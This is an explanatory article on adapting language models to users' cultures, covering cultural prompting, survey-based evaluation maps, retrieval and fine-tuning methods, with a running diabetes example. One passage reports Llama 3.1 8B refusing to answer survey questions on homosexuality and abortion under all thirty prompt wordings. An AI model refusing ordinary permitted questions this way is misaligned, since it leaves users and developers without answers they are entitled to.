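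By default, Anthropic keeps details such as health, ethnicity and religion out of Claude's memory. This protects privacy but limits adaptation, because a model often needs these details to adapt medical advice. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the company's announcement, gives the example of someone planning meals who may be tired of explaining a gluten allergy. Users can opt in to saving sensitive details, and they see a notice each time Claude saves one. Claude does not save some details, including immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks.

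Accurate data about someone's life can still mislead a model. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead the model to assume that the user loves golf. In the full example, which MediaPost reports, it is the user's son who loves golf. Similarly, after a month of questions about blood sugar and tablets from the child in the diabetes case, an assistant might wrongly conclude that the child has diabetes.

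### Asking instead of guessing

Clinicians can avoid much of this guesswork by asking. *Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) gives short, open questions for drawing out a patient's explanatory model. They cover most parts of the model, including cause and severity, as well as what the patient calls the problem and what the patient most fears about the illness and the treatment. The questions are about the patient, not an ethnic group, so a doctor asks "What do you call this problem?" rather than what Mexicans call it.

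Kleinman and Benson object that training in cultural competence often reduces culture to a list of dos and don'ts for each ethnic group, as though everyone in the group held the same beliefs. They give the example of "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't", and point out that millions of Chinese people do not eat pork and that one of the two of them is Jewish and loves it. Many people also belong to more than one group.

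A checklist can also direct attention to culture when the problem lies elsewhere. Kleinman and Benson describe a Mexican man in California who had HIV and did not regularly bring his four-year-old son, who also had it, to the clinic. The clinicians blamed a radically different cultural understanding of the disease. An anthropologist who talked to him found that he understood HIV and its treatment very well. He had no time for the appointments because he was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts. A model that had inferred "Mexican" from his name and then adapted its explanation of HIV would have repeated the clinicians' mistake.

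Psychiatrists have a more formal version of such questions, the Cultural Formulation Interview, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013 with its diagnostic manual. Its 16 questions cover how patients define the problem, what they think caused it, who supports them, how they have coped and sought help before, and what help they want now. According to *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, from the European Psychiatric Association, the interview takes about 20 minutes and clinicians need about an hour to learn it. Another version, for relatives and other people close to the patient, has 17 questions, according to *The effect of the cultural formulation interview on therapeutic working alliance*. This version is a better fit for a child writing about a parent.

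People who ask a chatbot what to cook for dinner are unlikely to answer 16 questions first. The chatbot can ask one or two, so it needs to choose those that could change its answer. Suppose a user whose account name is Amina writes, "My mother has type 2 diabetes and won't be eating until evening for the next few weeks. What should she do about her tablets?" A model might infer from the name and the pattern of meals that the family is Muslim and the mother is fasting for Ramadan. It could then give advice about the meal before dawn.

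Suppose the model instead replies that she should check with her clinic before changing any tablets, because some can make blood sugar fall dangerously low in a person who isn't eating. It then asks, "Which tablets does she take, does she drink during the day, and would she be willing to eat if her sugar dropped?" Amina answers that her mother takes gliclazide, drinks water and coffee, and would certainly eat, since she is only copying a neighbour who lost weight this way. Gliclazide can cause low blood sugar, so the model can now give a specific, urgent warning. The advice about a meal before dawn would have been useless. If the mother had been fasting for Ramadan, the same three questions would still have worked, and Amina could have mentioned religion if she thought it mattered.

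### When a question is worth the trouble

A guess would usually be right in a case like Amina's. Suppose 100 people send her message and 90 of their mothers are fasting for Ramadan. A model that guesses helps 90 families and misleads ten, while one that asks delays all 100 by a few seconds. Guessing is reasonable if they want ideas for the evening meal, because anyone can ignore a bad suggestion. If they are asking about tablets that could make someone collapse, ten wrong answers are much worse than 100 short delays. The same ten families would also tend to get worse answers on other subjects, because they don't fit their group's pattern. When there are only two or three possibilities, a model can often avoid both the delay and the wrong guesses by answering for each of them.

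Asking users about their background can also do harm. Kleinman and Benson warn that patients may find attention to cultural difference intrusive, or feel singled out and stigmatised by it. They still advise clinicians to begin by asking about ethnic identity and whether it matters to the patient. That makes sense in a clinic, where the two people can see each other and have time to talk, but a question about ethnic identity would be a strange reply to a typed question about tablets. It is less intrusive for a model to ask about the practice that affects its advice, such as fasting. The model should also ask everyone who describes the same situation. If it asks a user named Amina about fasting but not one named Emma, it is already making an inference from the name, which the question was supposed to avoid.

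The evidence against guessing a user's background is stronger than the evidence for asking about it. Kleinman and Benson concede that research has not shown that systematic attention to culture improves care, and *What is culturally informed psychiatry?* lists this lack of evidence among anthropologists' main criticisms of the formulation behind the psychiatric interview. The main argument for asking in a chat is that users can see a question, refuse to answer it or correct a mistaken premise, whereas they usually cannot see an inference and may not get a truthful answer if they ask about it. Kantharuban and colleagues and Neplenbroek and colleagues both conclude that users should know when a model has inferred their identity and should control whether it uses the inference.

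Asking still leaves a privacy problem, because the answer is also personal information. If the assistant stores the answer, it won't have to ask again in later conversations, but it may bring the answer up where the user does not want it. In the diabetes case, the child controls the memory settings, but the details about illness, food and healers are about the mother, who may not know the conversation took place.

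## Adapting a model by what is put in the prompt

Suppose the child has told the assistant that the mother lives in a Zapotec village in Oaxaca, cooks mostly with maize and beans, and also sees a healer. The easiest way for a developer to make a model use these details is through the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In most chatbots, the prompt combines the conversation with a system prompt, instructions that the developer writes and users rarely see. Changing the prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, so a developer can try a new wording in minutes and drop it if the answers get worse.

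### Cultural prompting

To use cultural prompting, the developer decides which culture to name, writes an instruction about it and puts the instruction in the system prompt. The user's question stays the same. The developer then compares the new answers with those the model gives without the instruction. For the diabetes question, the instruction might be:

> The user's mother lives in a Zapotec village in Oaxaca, Mexico. Suggest meals made from foods that are easy to get there. Do not assume what she believes about her illness or who makes decisions in her family. If either matters, ask. Keep the medical facts the same.

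Researchers have mostly tested a blunter instruction, which tells the model to pretend to be someone from the culture. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; extended to newer models in 2024) began its prompts with lines such as "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", followed by a survey question and its permitted answers. Yao and colleagues (2026) used more careful role-play prompts, which asked for the perspective of "values and social norms widely shared" in a country today and told the model to avoid stereotypes. A model can follow that last instruction only if it can tell a shared norm from a stereotype, and a developer cannot assume that it can.

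### Distance on a map of countries

Tao and colleagues used the Inglehart–Welzel map to measure the effect of their prompts. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised the map to compare countries' values. It uses ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust in other people, the importance of God, abortion, national pride and what children should learn at home. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the two weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation between respondents, and these become the map's axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the answers, so countries that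 are close together on the map can still disagree about a lot.

A model that answers the same ten questions also gets a point on the map. The distance between two points is the length of the straight line between them:

distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the measurement and placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18). They give (3.35, 0.50) as the reference position from the original study. The two points are about 0.45 apart, which is about the distance between GPT-4o and Switzerland in the original study. Part of the difference may come from the map, which Nguyen and Ahmad fitted to 88 countries instead of 107.

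Without a country in the prompt, all five of the GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance for 71% of countries and territories, but the effect varied enormously:

| GPT-4o's distance from | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
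| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| All 107, on average | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o's default answers already matched Finland, so almost any large change in them when the prompt named the country would have made the match worse. This does not explain the result for Taiwan, which the default answers matched poorly to begin with.

Nguyen and Ahmad give a reason to distrust the smaller changes. They put the questions to 12 models in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Tone alone moved the answers of Mistral 7B, a small open model, by 2.41 units, almost three times the average improvement that GPT-4o got from a country's name. This was the largest shift, and another small model moved by only 0.11. Tao and colleagues averaged their results over ten wordings, but these were all neutral variations, such as "typical person" for "average human being".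 The improvement for Jordan was 3.74 units, which is larger than any shift from tone that Nguyen and Ahmad found.

### Would an irrelevant detail do the same?

If tone can affect a model this much, naming a country might also change its answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the country. Researchers can check this with a control prompt, which adds a detail that should make no difference. Suppose that naming Mexico changes a model's answers to 20 questions out of 100. If adding a house number instead changes 18 answers, the 20 changes are weak evidence of cultural adaptation.

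*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) ran this kind of test on four models. It applied both cultural and neutral details to questions where culture should matter and to questions where it should not. Every model except GPT-4 varied its answers in all these conditions, so a changed answer from the other three was not evidence that the model had used any knowledge of the culture.

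Irrelevant details in the prompt seem to affect stronger models less. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude labelled texts as people with various backgrounds might. Adding placebo details did not notably change how closely their labels matched those of real people. This result is weaker than it may appear, because an irrelevant detail could change many labels, some for better and some for worse, without changing the average match.

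A poor result can also mislead. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, point out that producing a culturally fitting answer is harder than recognising one, so a model may fail because the task is difficult and not because the model is biased. They propose also running the test in reverse, asking the model to infer the background from the answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) takes other precautions in a test of 23 open models. It compares each prompt containing a demographic profile with one that has none, and repeats the whole test with a differently structured prompt.

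### Naming the culture or switching the language

Rystrøm and colleagues found that a user's language does little to bring in its speakers' values, but a developer might still hope that it would strengthen an explicit instruction. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) compared the effects of prompt language and explicit instructions. In late 2024 and April 2025, they put 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the questions in 11 languages, each paired with a country, such as Portuguese with Brazil. Fluent first-language speakers checked the translations.

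Some prompts were in the local language and named no culture. Others named one, for example by asking in Portuguese or English for a reply "from the perspective of" a Brazilian person. Naming the perspective brought the answers closer to the country's survey results than switching the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in English. Even then, the models stayed too close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whether their developers were American, European or Chinese.

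Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues offer a likely explanation in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. Models seem to have learned more about other places than they use by default. They often give English-centred answers even when writing in another language, but give much more local answers once the prompt states the cultural context. A health service for Brazilians should therefore mention Brazil in its system prompt rather than rely on its users writing in Portuguese. However, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, report that both the prompt's language and a stated cultural context affect replies to a message about a friend's mild depression.

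### Imitating a person, serving a user and forecasting answers

A developer who writes "Oaxaca" into a prompt may want the model to speak as a person from Oaxaca (imitation), to remain an assistant and help a user from there (service), or to predict what people there would say (forecasting). These goals can call for very different answers about the mother's tablets. If many people in her village thought that a fright had caused her diabetes, a model that imitated them well might state this as fact, and a model that forecast their views well would report that many of them believe it. A good assistant would explain what the tablets do, and perhaps ask what she thinks caused the illness.

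Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how much the choice matters. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. One version of each prompt did not mention a country. For Mexico, the other versions added "I am from Mexico", "Answer as if you are from Mexico" or "How do you think someone from Mexico would answer?", translated where necessary.

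They then measured the gap between the model's answer and the real distribution of answers in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt's score is how much it reduces this gap compared with the model's default answer in English. GPT-5.4's average gap was 0.343 for its default answers and 0.270 for its forecasts, so forecasting scored 0.073, a reduction of about a fifth. A negative score means the prompt moved the answers further from the survey.

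| | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How do you think…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting produced the answers closest to the surveys in three of the models but made hardly any difference in Claude. Gemini's top score is less impressive because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. No model could have matched the surveys exactly, because each gave a single answer and people within every country disagree.

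The scores for "I am from Mexico" measure how far a user's nationality sways the opinions a model states. The low scores don't show that the models serve Mexicans badly. To show that, a test would have to check whether the answers helped the user. Every prompt ended with an instruction to choose, if unsure, the option closest to "your view", and the user being Mexican is no obvious reason for a model to state a different view of abortion. Wedgwood and colleagues accept that the right behaviour here is unclear.

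The results suggest a way to combine the tasks. If the child asks how the village will react to the mother giving up a festival meal, the model could first forecast the reaction and then use the forecast in its advice. It could do this without imitating a villager, and the forecast could include disagreement among villagers, which imitation tends to lose because it pulls answers towards the group's typical answer.

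The forecast's accuracy would depend on the subject and the place. The models improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and did badly on trust in institutions and on democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and underestimated it in China. Improvements were largest for countries that differ conspicuously from the models' defaults. Three of the four models improved most on Jordan, while all four improved little on Britain, Canada and the United States. Finland's result in the study by Tao and colleagues fits this pattern, since it too needed only a small adjustment. A prompt meant to capture how Oaxaca differs from the rest of Mexico might well help little for the same reason.

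### Letting a program write the prompt

All these prompts were written by hand, and better wording might have done more. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) uses a toolkit called DSPy to search for better wording automatically. A language model proposes several instructions, and the model under test follows each one while answering the ten map questions for a set of training countries. The program calculates the average distance between the positions given by the model's answers and the countries' real positions. It keeps the instructions with the smallest average distance and uses the results to guide the search for better ones.

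The researchers optimised the instructions on 80% of the countries and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this five times with different countries held out. They tried two search methods, each with a large and a small model proposing the instructions. The table gives the average distances for the best combination, alongside those for a handwritten prompt of the form "You are a citizen of X".

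| Model | No country named | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Optimised prompts did better than the handwritten prompt in four models and worse in Llama 3.3. Optimisation also depended on a capable model to propose the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, the same search method produced worse prompts than the handwritten one for three of the five models.

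The averages also hide large differences between countries. In GPT-OSS 120B, optimisation reduced the distance from Jordan by 4.29 units compared with a prompt that named no country, but reduced the distance from the United States by only 0.14. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that some optimised prompts improved the average but worsened the match for particular countries or regions. A developer who wants to serve one country therefore has to check the result for that country.

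The test used countries that were new to the program but the same ten questions. An instruction could therefore score well by steering the model on those ten subjects without improving it on others, such as who should hear a diagnosis first. Eren and colleagues also warn that a shorter distance on the map may not mean more appropriate behaviour in open-ended conversation.

### Looking up norms and guidelines

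An instruction that only names a country depends on what the model already knows about that country. Retrieval supplies knowledge the model lacks. The developer collects documents, and software converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the documents with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt.

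Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, used retrieval to build CulturalPersonas, a test of whether models can express personality as people in different countries do. They collected 30 highly cited academic articles on the culture of each of six countries. GPT-4o used the retrieved documents to write ten norms per country, and two students who had grown up there checked them. One Brazilian norm concerns *jeitinho*, finding a quick and creative way around a problem. The researchers then told each model to imagine being "born and raised" in the country and familiar with its traditions, and added two of the norms as examples.

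The models answered questions about everyday situations, and the researchers compared the resulting personality scores with those of real people from the same country. When they removed the country and the norms from the prompt, the average distance from the Brazilian scores rose by 31.2%. The style of the answers also changed. When asked for feedback on a colleague's presentation, a model without these details bluntly recommended moving a section. When the prompt included Japan and its norms of group harmony, the model thanked the colleague and offered to discuss improvements in private.

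This experiment cannot show how much the retrieved norms contributed, because the researchers removed the country's name at the same time. They also wrote the CulturalPersonas situations from the same list of norms, so a norm in the prompt could hint at the expected answer. The models were small or inexpensive (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B), and the Saudi comparison included only 98 people.

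A clinic in Oaxaca could use the same method with more practical documents, such as the Mexican diabetes guideline, a list of the medicines it stocks and a table of the carbohydrates in local dishes. Staff could read these documents, correct them and replace them when they go out of date, which they can't do with knowledge the model learned in training. The search can still retrieve the wrong document. If a German doctor asks about osteoporosis, it might return the American guideline, which uses a different risk calculator, and the model would then give a confident answer based on the wrong calculator.

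A model should use retrieved norms more cautiously than retrieved guidelines. A list of medicines in stock is true for every patient at the clinic, but a norm may not be, even if it comes from a well-cited article, so the model should use it only to decide what questions to ask.

### What a prompt leaves to training

Prompting can bring out local knowledge that a model doesn't use by default, supply facts it never learned, and change its task from imitating people to helping them. It can do little about subjects the prompt doesn't mention. If a system prompt describes the food in Oaxaca but not how families there make decisions, the model relies on its default values about family decisions. Those defaults also affect its answers when the prompt does address the subject, as in the persistent lean towards Dutch, German, American and Japanese values.

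Training also determines how consistently a model follows its instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, and 25 of 29 rewordings of the system prompt produced a different score from the original wording, even though each prompt asked for the answer of an ordinary human being. A developer who tests only one wording of a cultural prompt could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the culture.

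Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts. They attribute the refusals to the model's safety training. The prompts varied the tone and the description of the respondent and did not name a country, so a cultural prompt might have worked better. But if a model refused to discuss abortion in every wording a clinic tried, the clinic would probably have to train it further or choose another one.

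## Adapting a model by further training

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A clinic that fine-tuned a model for Oaxaca would not have to describe local families in every prompt. But it would need many examples of the answers it wanted, and it could not fix a mistake by rewriting a sentence in the prompt.

Training every parameter is expensive, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small additional set, called an adapter. A developer can keep several adapters for the same model and switch between them.

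### From a survey answer to a training pair

The World Values Survey asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. This is one of 50 survey questions that Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, turned into training data. They grouped countries by language, chose Mexico and Argentina to represent "Spanish" culture, and averaged the answers. Suppose that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree", and that the average is 1.8 in Mexico and 2.6 in Argentina (both figures are invented). The joint average is 2.2, which rounds to 2, or "agree". Adding numbered options and a line that names the culture gives a training pair like this:

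| Input | Target answer |
|---|---|
| You are a Spanish chatbot that knows Spanish very well. Answer with a number from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree): do adult children have a duty to give their parents long-term care? | 2 |

The pair no longer shows that Mexicans agreed more strongly than Argentines, or that some people in both countries disagreed. Li, Sitaram and colleagues checked by hand that the countries whose answers they averaged had answered similarly, and they suggest training separate models where the answers differ.

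### What training minimises

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to make the target answers more probable. For N pairs of an input x and a target y, it minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model gives the target after reading the input. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.2, the pair above contributes −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.22.

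A model trained on one answer per question learns to give that answer every time, because the loss is lowest when the target has a probability of 1. If the developer instead includes a separate question-and-answer pair for each respondent, and 60% agree while 40% disagree, the loss is lowest when the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A developer therefore chooses between matching an average and matching a distribution when preparing the data, perhaps without noticing.

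Training on preferences uses two answers to the same question and a record of which one somebody preferred. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, minimises

L(θ) = −log σ(β [log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and p₀ the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, but people often prefer an answer for its length or helpfulness, so their preferences are weak evidence of their values.

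With a reward, the model writes its own answers and a scorer rates them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, use a method called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model answers each question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the answers and over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each:

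min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β·KL

Here A is the advantage and ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" term removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction ε in one step, and KL measures how far the model has drifted from the original. The model learns only from differences between answers in the group, so it learns nothing from four equally good answers.

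### Early methods: making more data from a survey

Fifty training pairs are too few, so Li, Sitaram and colleagues used GPT-4 to help reword the questions without changing the answers. They turned each question into five new sentences and swapped in synonyms to make two versions of each sentence, which gave 500 new pairs. Fifty people rated a sample of the new questions 4.6 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. The method still made mistakes, and in one published example it changed the goal of making one's parents proud into a hope "to bring vanity to my parents".

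The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for nine cultures, at about $6 per model. They tested the tuned models on 59 datasets, mostly of texts that people had labelled for categories such as hate speech, offensive language and spam. The models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average and roughly matched GPT-4. Performance fell on every task when the researchers used more than 500 generated pairs, possibly because the model was fitting the wording of the 50 questions too closely.

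The comparison with retrieval was unfair. The researchers found that giving GPT-3.5 Wikipedia text about each culture helped little, but the "Spanish" text described Spain and the "Portuguese" text described Portugal, while the tests came mainly from Latin America. The tests also have little to do with family or health, and some aren't from the right culture. One of the "Korean" datasets, for example, consists of English-language Reddit posts. Later studies reused most of this collection, so their scores on it have the same problems.

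Several of the same researchers then tried to produce richer data. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) started from 4,100 survey answers and had GPT-3.5 play both sides of a conversation about each question. One character, Lily, came from an English-speaking culture, and the other, such as Abdul or Javier, came from the target culture. The prompt included the survey's answer and an instruction for the characters to conform to it, because Abdul otherwise tended to contradict Arab respondents' answers.

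GPT-4 extracted opinions from the dialogues and compared each with the survey answer. It dropped irrelevant opinions and rewrote contradictory ones, keeping the rewritten opinions only if they agreed with the survey answer. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and used the remaining 41,000 samples to tune eight versions of GPT-3.5. These beat GPT-4 at detecting offensive and other unwanted content in five of the eight cultures. The number of passes through the data, which the researchers adjusted to improve performance, ranged from 2 for Korean to 12 for Arabic. If they adjusted it using the test data, the scores are too high.

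CulturePark also included a study in which 24 participants learned about a culture by talking to either a tuned model or GPT-4, then answered Hofstede's questionnaire as they thought members of that culture would. Those who used the tuned models came closer to Hofstede's country scores (an average distance of 176, against 216) and were more satisfied, though only two people used each model for each culture. Many participants found GPT-4 vague because it stayed neutral even when told to act as someone from the culture, whereas the tuned models gave clear opinions. Such opinions may help a student learn a country's average views, but a patient usually needs advice rather than simulated opinions from someone of their culture.

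### Training on a model's own changes of answer

For CultureSPA, the method in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024), the researchers generated almost 13,000 questions in the style of the World Values Survey. Llama 3 8B answered each one 19 times, once with no culture named and once for each of 18 countries. The method does not use people's survey answers for training.

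The researchers kept an answer only if naming the country had changed it. They assumed that an answer that stays the same for every country probably reflects the model's defaults, while one that changes reflects knowledge about the country. The filter left 62,127 examples, about 27% of the possible total. The researchers then trained the model to give the changed answer whenever a prompt named that country.

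Xu and colleagues tested this assumption by training on other selections of the same size. Training on unchanged answers made the model match Asian and African countries less well, a random selection improved the match, and changed answers improved it most, so the assumption seems partly right. But the placebo experiments showed that irrelevant details in a prompt can also change a model's answers. CultureSPA has no control for this, so some of the 62,127 examples are probably noise.

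The improvement was small. To measure it, the researchers compared the model's answer to each survey question, r, with the most common answer in the country, a:

score = 100 × (1 − √Σ(a − r)² / maximum possible distance)

With a simple prompt naming the country, training raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.29. Kenya, Nigeria and the United States each gained more than two points, but Ethiopia lost 1.45, and scores for Germany and China also fell. A longer prompt, which asked the model to consider which cultures resemble the target and which differ from it, reached 67.50 without any training. Bolivia's score rose from 60.42 to 64.07, but the supposedly similar cultures were Zimbabwe, India and Ukraine, so a better understanding of Bolivia seems unlikely to explain the gain.

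Training raised the score from 67.66 to 69.11 even with the best prompts, which combined the longer prompt with real answers to five similar survey questions. General knowledge hardly changed after training, but the score on a school mathematics test fell from 79.3 to 77.9.

### Adding descriptions and scenarios to survey data

All these methods start from survey questions about opinions, which rarely describe how people behave. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether such data can make a model behave differently for different cultures. Using the CultureLLM survey data, they trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, then tested every adapter on offensive-language data from all ten. If the training had captured the cultures, the Korean adapter, for example, should have done best on the Korean data.

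They summarised the results in a distinctiveness score. For each culture, it divides the matching adapter's result by the best result any adapter got on that culture's data, and then takes the average:

C-DIST = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Mⱼᵢ is the result of culture j's adapter on culture i's data. If the Korean adapter scores 40 on the Korean data and the Arabic adapter scores 50 on the same data, Korea contributes 40/50, or 0.8. With survey data alone, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.76, and a culture's own adapter was often not the best one on its data.

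The researchers then added NormAd, a collection of social norms with example situations, and Wikipedia articles about each culture. The table gives the results for Llama. The last two columns are F1 scores, which combine how often a model's labels are right with how many cases it catches. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of subjects such as biology, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training data | Distinctiveness | Offensive language | MMLU |
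|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.0 | 45.4 |
| Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 38.4 | 19.6 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| All three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |

Scenarios seem to help Llama because they show how a norm applies in a particular situation. The other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, benefited much less. Adding NormAd to the survey raised distinctiveness by only 0.02 in both, and Qwen became slightly worse at detecting offensive language. More cultural text is not always better, since both models had their lowest distinctiveness when all three sources were used.

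The distinctiveness score is also flawed because ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1, since each would equal the best result on its own culture's data. Qwen's score of 0.92 with survey data alone could therefore mean that its adapters hardly differed. The researchers also ranked Llama's adapters on each culture's data, and the matching adapters ranked higher after the researchers added NormAd to the survey data.

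The changes in MMLU matter more for medicine. None of the survey questions tests scientific facts, yet training on them lowered Llama's average score by 2.6 points, and the effect depended on the culture. In a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, the Bengali adapter scored 48.7 and the English one 23.0, compared with 35.1 before training. Gemma's score fell to about 8 after training on NormAd alone, which is so low that the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, not just lost knowledge of the subjects tested. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on family values would have to test the model's medical knowledge again. Part of any improvement in the cultural results may also come from following instructions better, because survey training reduced the share of unusable answers from 21.2% to 10.8% in Llama and from 11.8% to zero in Gemma.

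### Rewarding answers that follow norms

CultureRL scores whole answers written by the model. Zhao and colleagues chose 62 World Values Survey questions that countries answered differently and that GPT-4o classified as relevant to cultural values. They turned each country's most common answer into a statement, such as "family is very important in my life" for Iraq, and grouped the statements into eight subjects, including religion, gender roles and work.

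During training, Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, answered questions from the CultureLLM data. For each question, software found the closest subject and gave that country's statements to GPT-4o mini, which scored the answer. An answer earned 1 if it supported at least one statement, −1 if it contradicted any of them, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive. The researchers compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the CultureLLM data, training either one model for each of nine countries or a single model for all of them. These are averages over the nine countries:

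| | Match with survey (higher is better) | Distance from Hofstede's scores (lower is better) | Detecting harmful content (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned, separate models | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuned, one model | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, separate models | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
| CultureRL, one model | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

CultureRL did better than fine-tuning on all three measures, though not in every country. On the survey, for example, the joint fine-tuned model matched South Korea slightly better than the joint CultureRL model did. The survey is not a fully independent test, because the rewards came from the most common answers to some of its questions. The improvement in detecting harmful content is better evidence, because nobody had labelled those texts with the 62 statements in mind.

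The scorer, GPT-4o mini, also made mistakes. When the researchers labelled 101 answers by hand using the Chinese norms, its labels matched theirs 81% of the time. The researchers did not report a similar check for the other eight countries.

A more basic problem is that the reward treats the majority's view as the right answer. A model that told an Iraqi user "families differ on this, so what does your mother want?" would probably get 0, while one that stated the Iraqi norm would get 1. In one published example, a user asks whether people who have cut off their family completely should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The CultureRL model for Iraq answers yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The fine-tuned model says it is understandable to feel conflicted and offers some considerations. Zhao and colleagues prefer the first answer because it is decisive and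 fits the survey. But someone who has cut off their family has departed from the norm, perhaps because of abuse, and the second answer seems more likely to help them.

### Training on cultural data that a model wrote

These methods differ in how much of their data comes from people. In CultureLLM, survey respondents supply the answers and GPT-4 only rewords the questions. In CulturePark, respondents supply an answer such as "strongly agree", and GPT-3.5 invents the reasons. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so the invented ones can't be checked against it. In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2025) criticise CulturePark's dialogues for lacking the grounding and diversity of real conversation. CultureSPA uses even less data from people, because the model also supplies the answers.

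CultureSPA trains a model on its own answers, but its scores compare the model with real survey respondents, so the small improvement cannot come from the model merely agreeing with itself. Training probably made the model use more of what it already knew about other countries. It also makes the model's errors more consistent. Suppose naming Mexico in the prompt changes a model's answers to 100 questions, and 65 of the new answers match what most Mexicans think. Training on all 100 reinforces 65 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. For a Zapotec village that appears in little of the model's training text, the share of wrong answers would probably be higher, and the method includes no way to detect this.

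Some errors are also predictable, because role-played answers vary too little and tend to reflect what people believe their community values. A model trained on thousands of them would learn to treat these beliefs as the community's actual values. CulturePark's filter reduces variation further by removing opinions that conflict with the survey's answer, including those that a minority of respondents hold.

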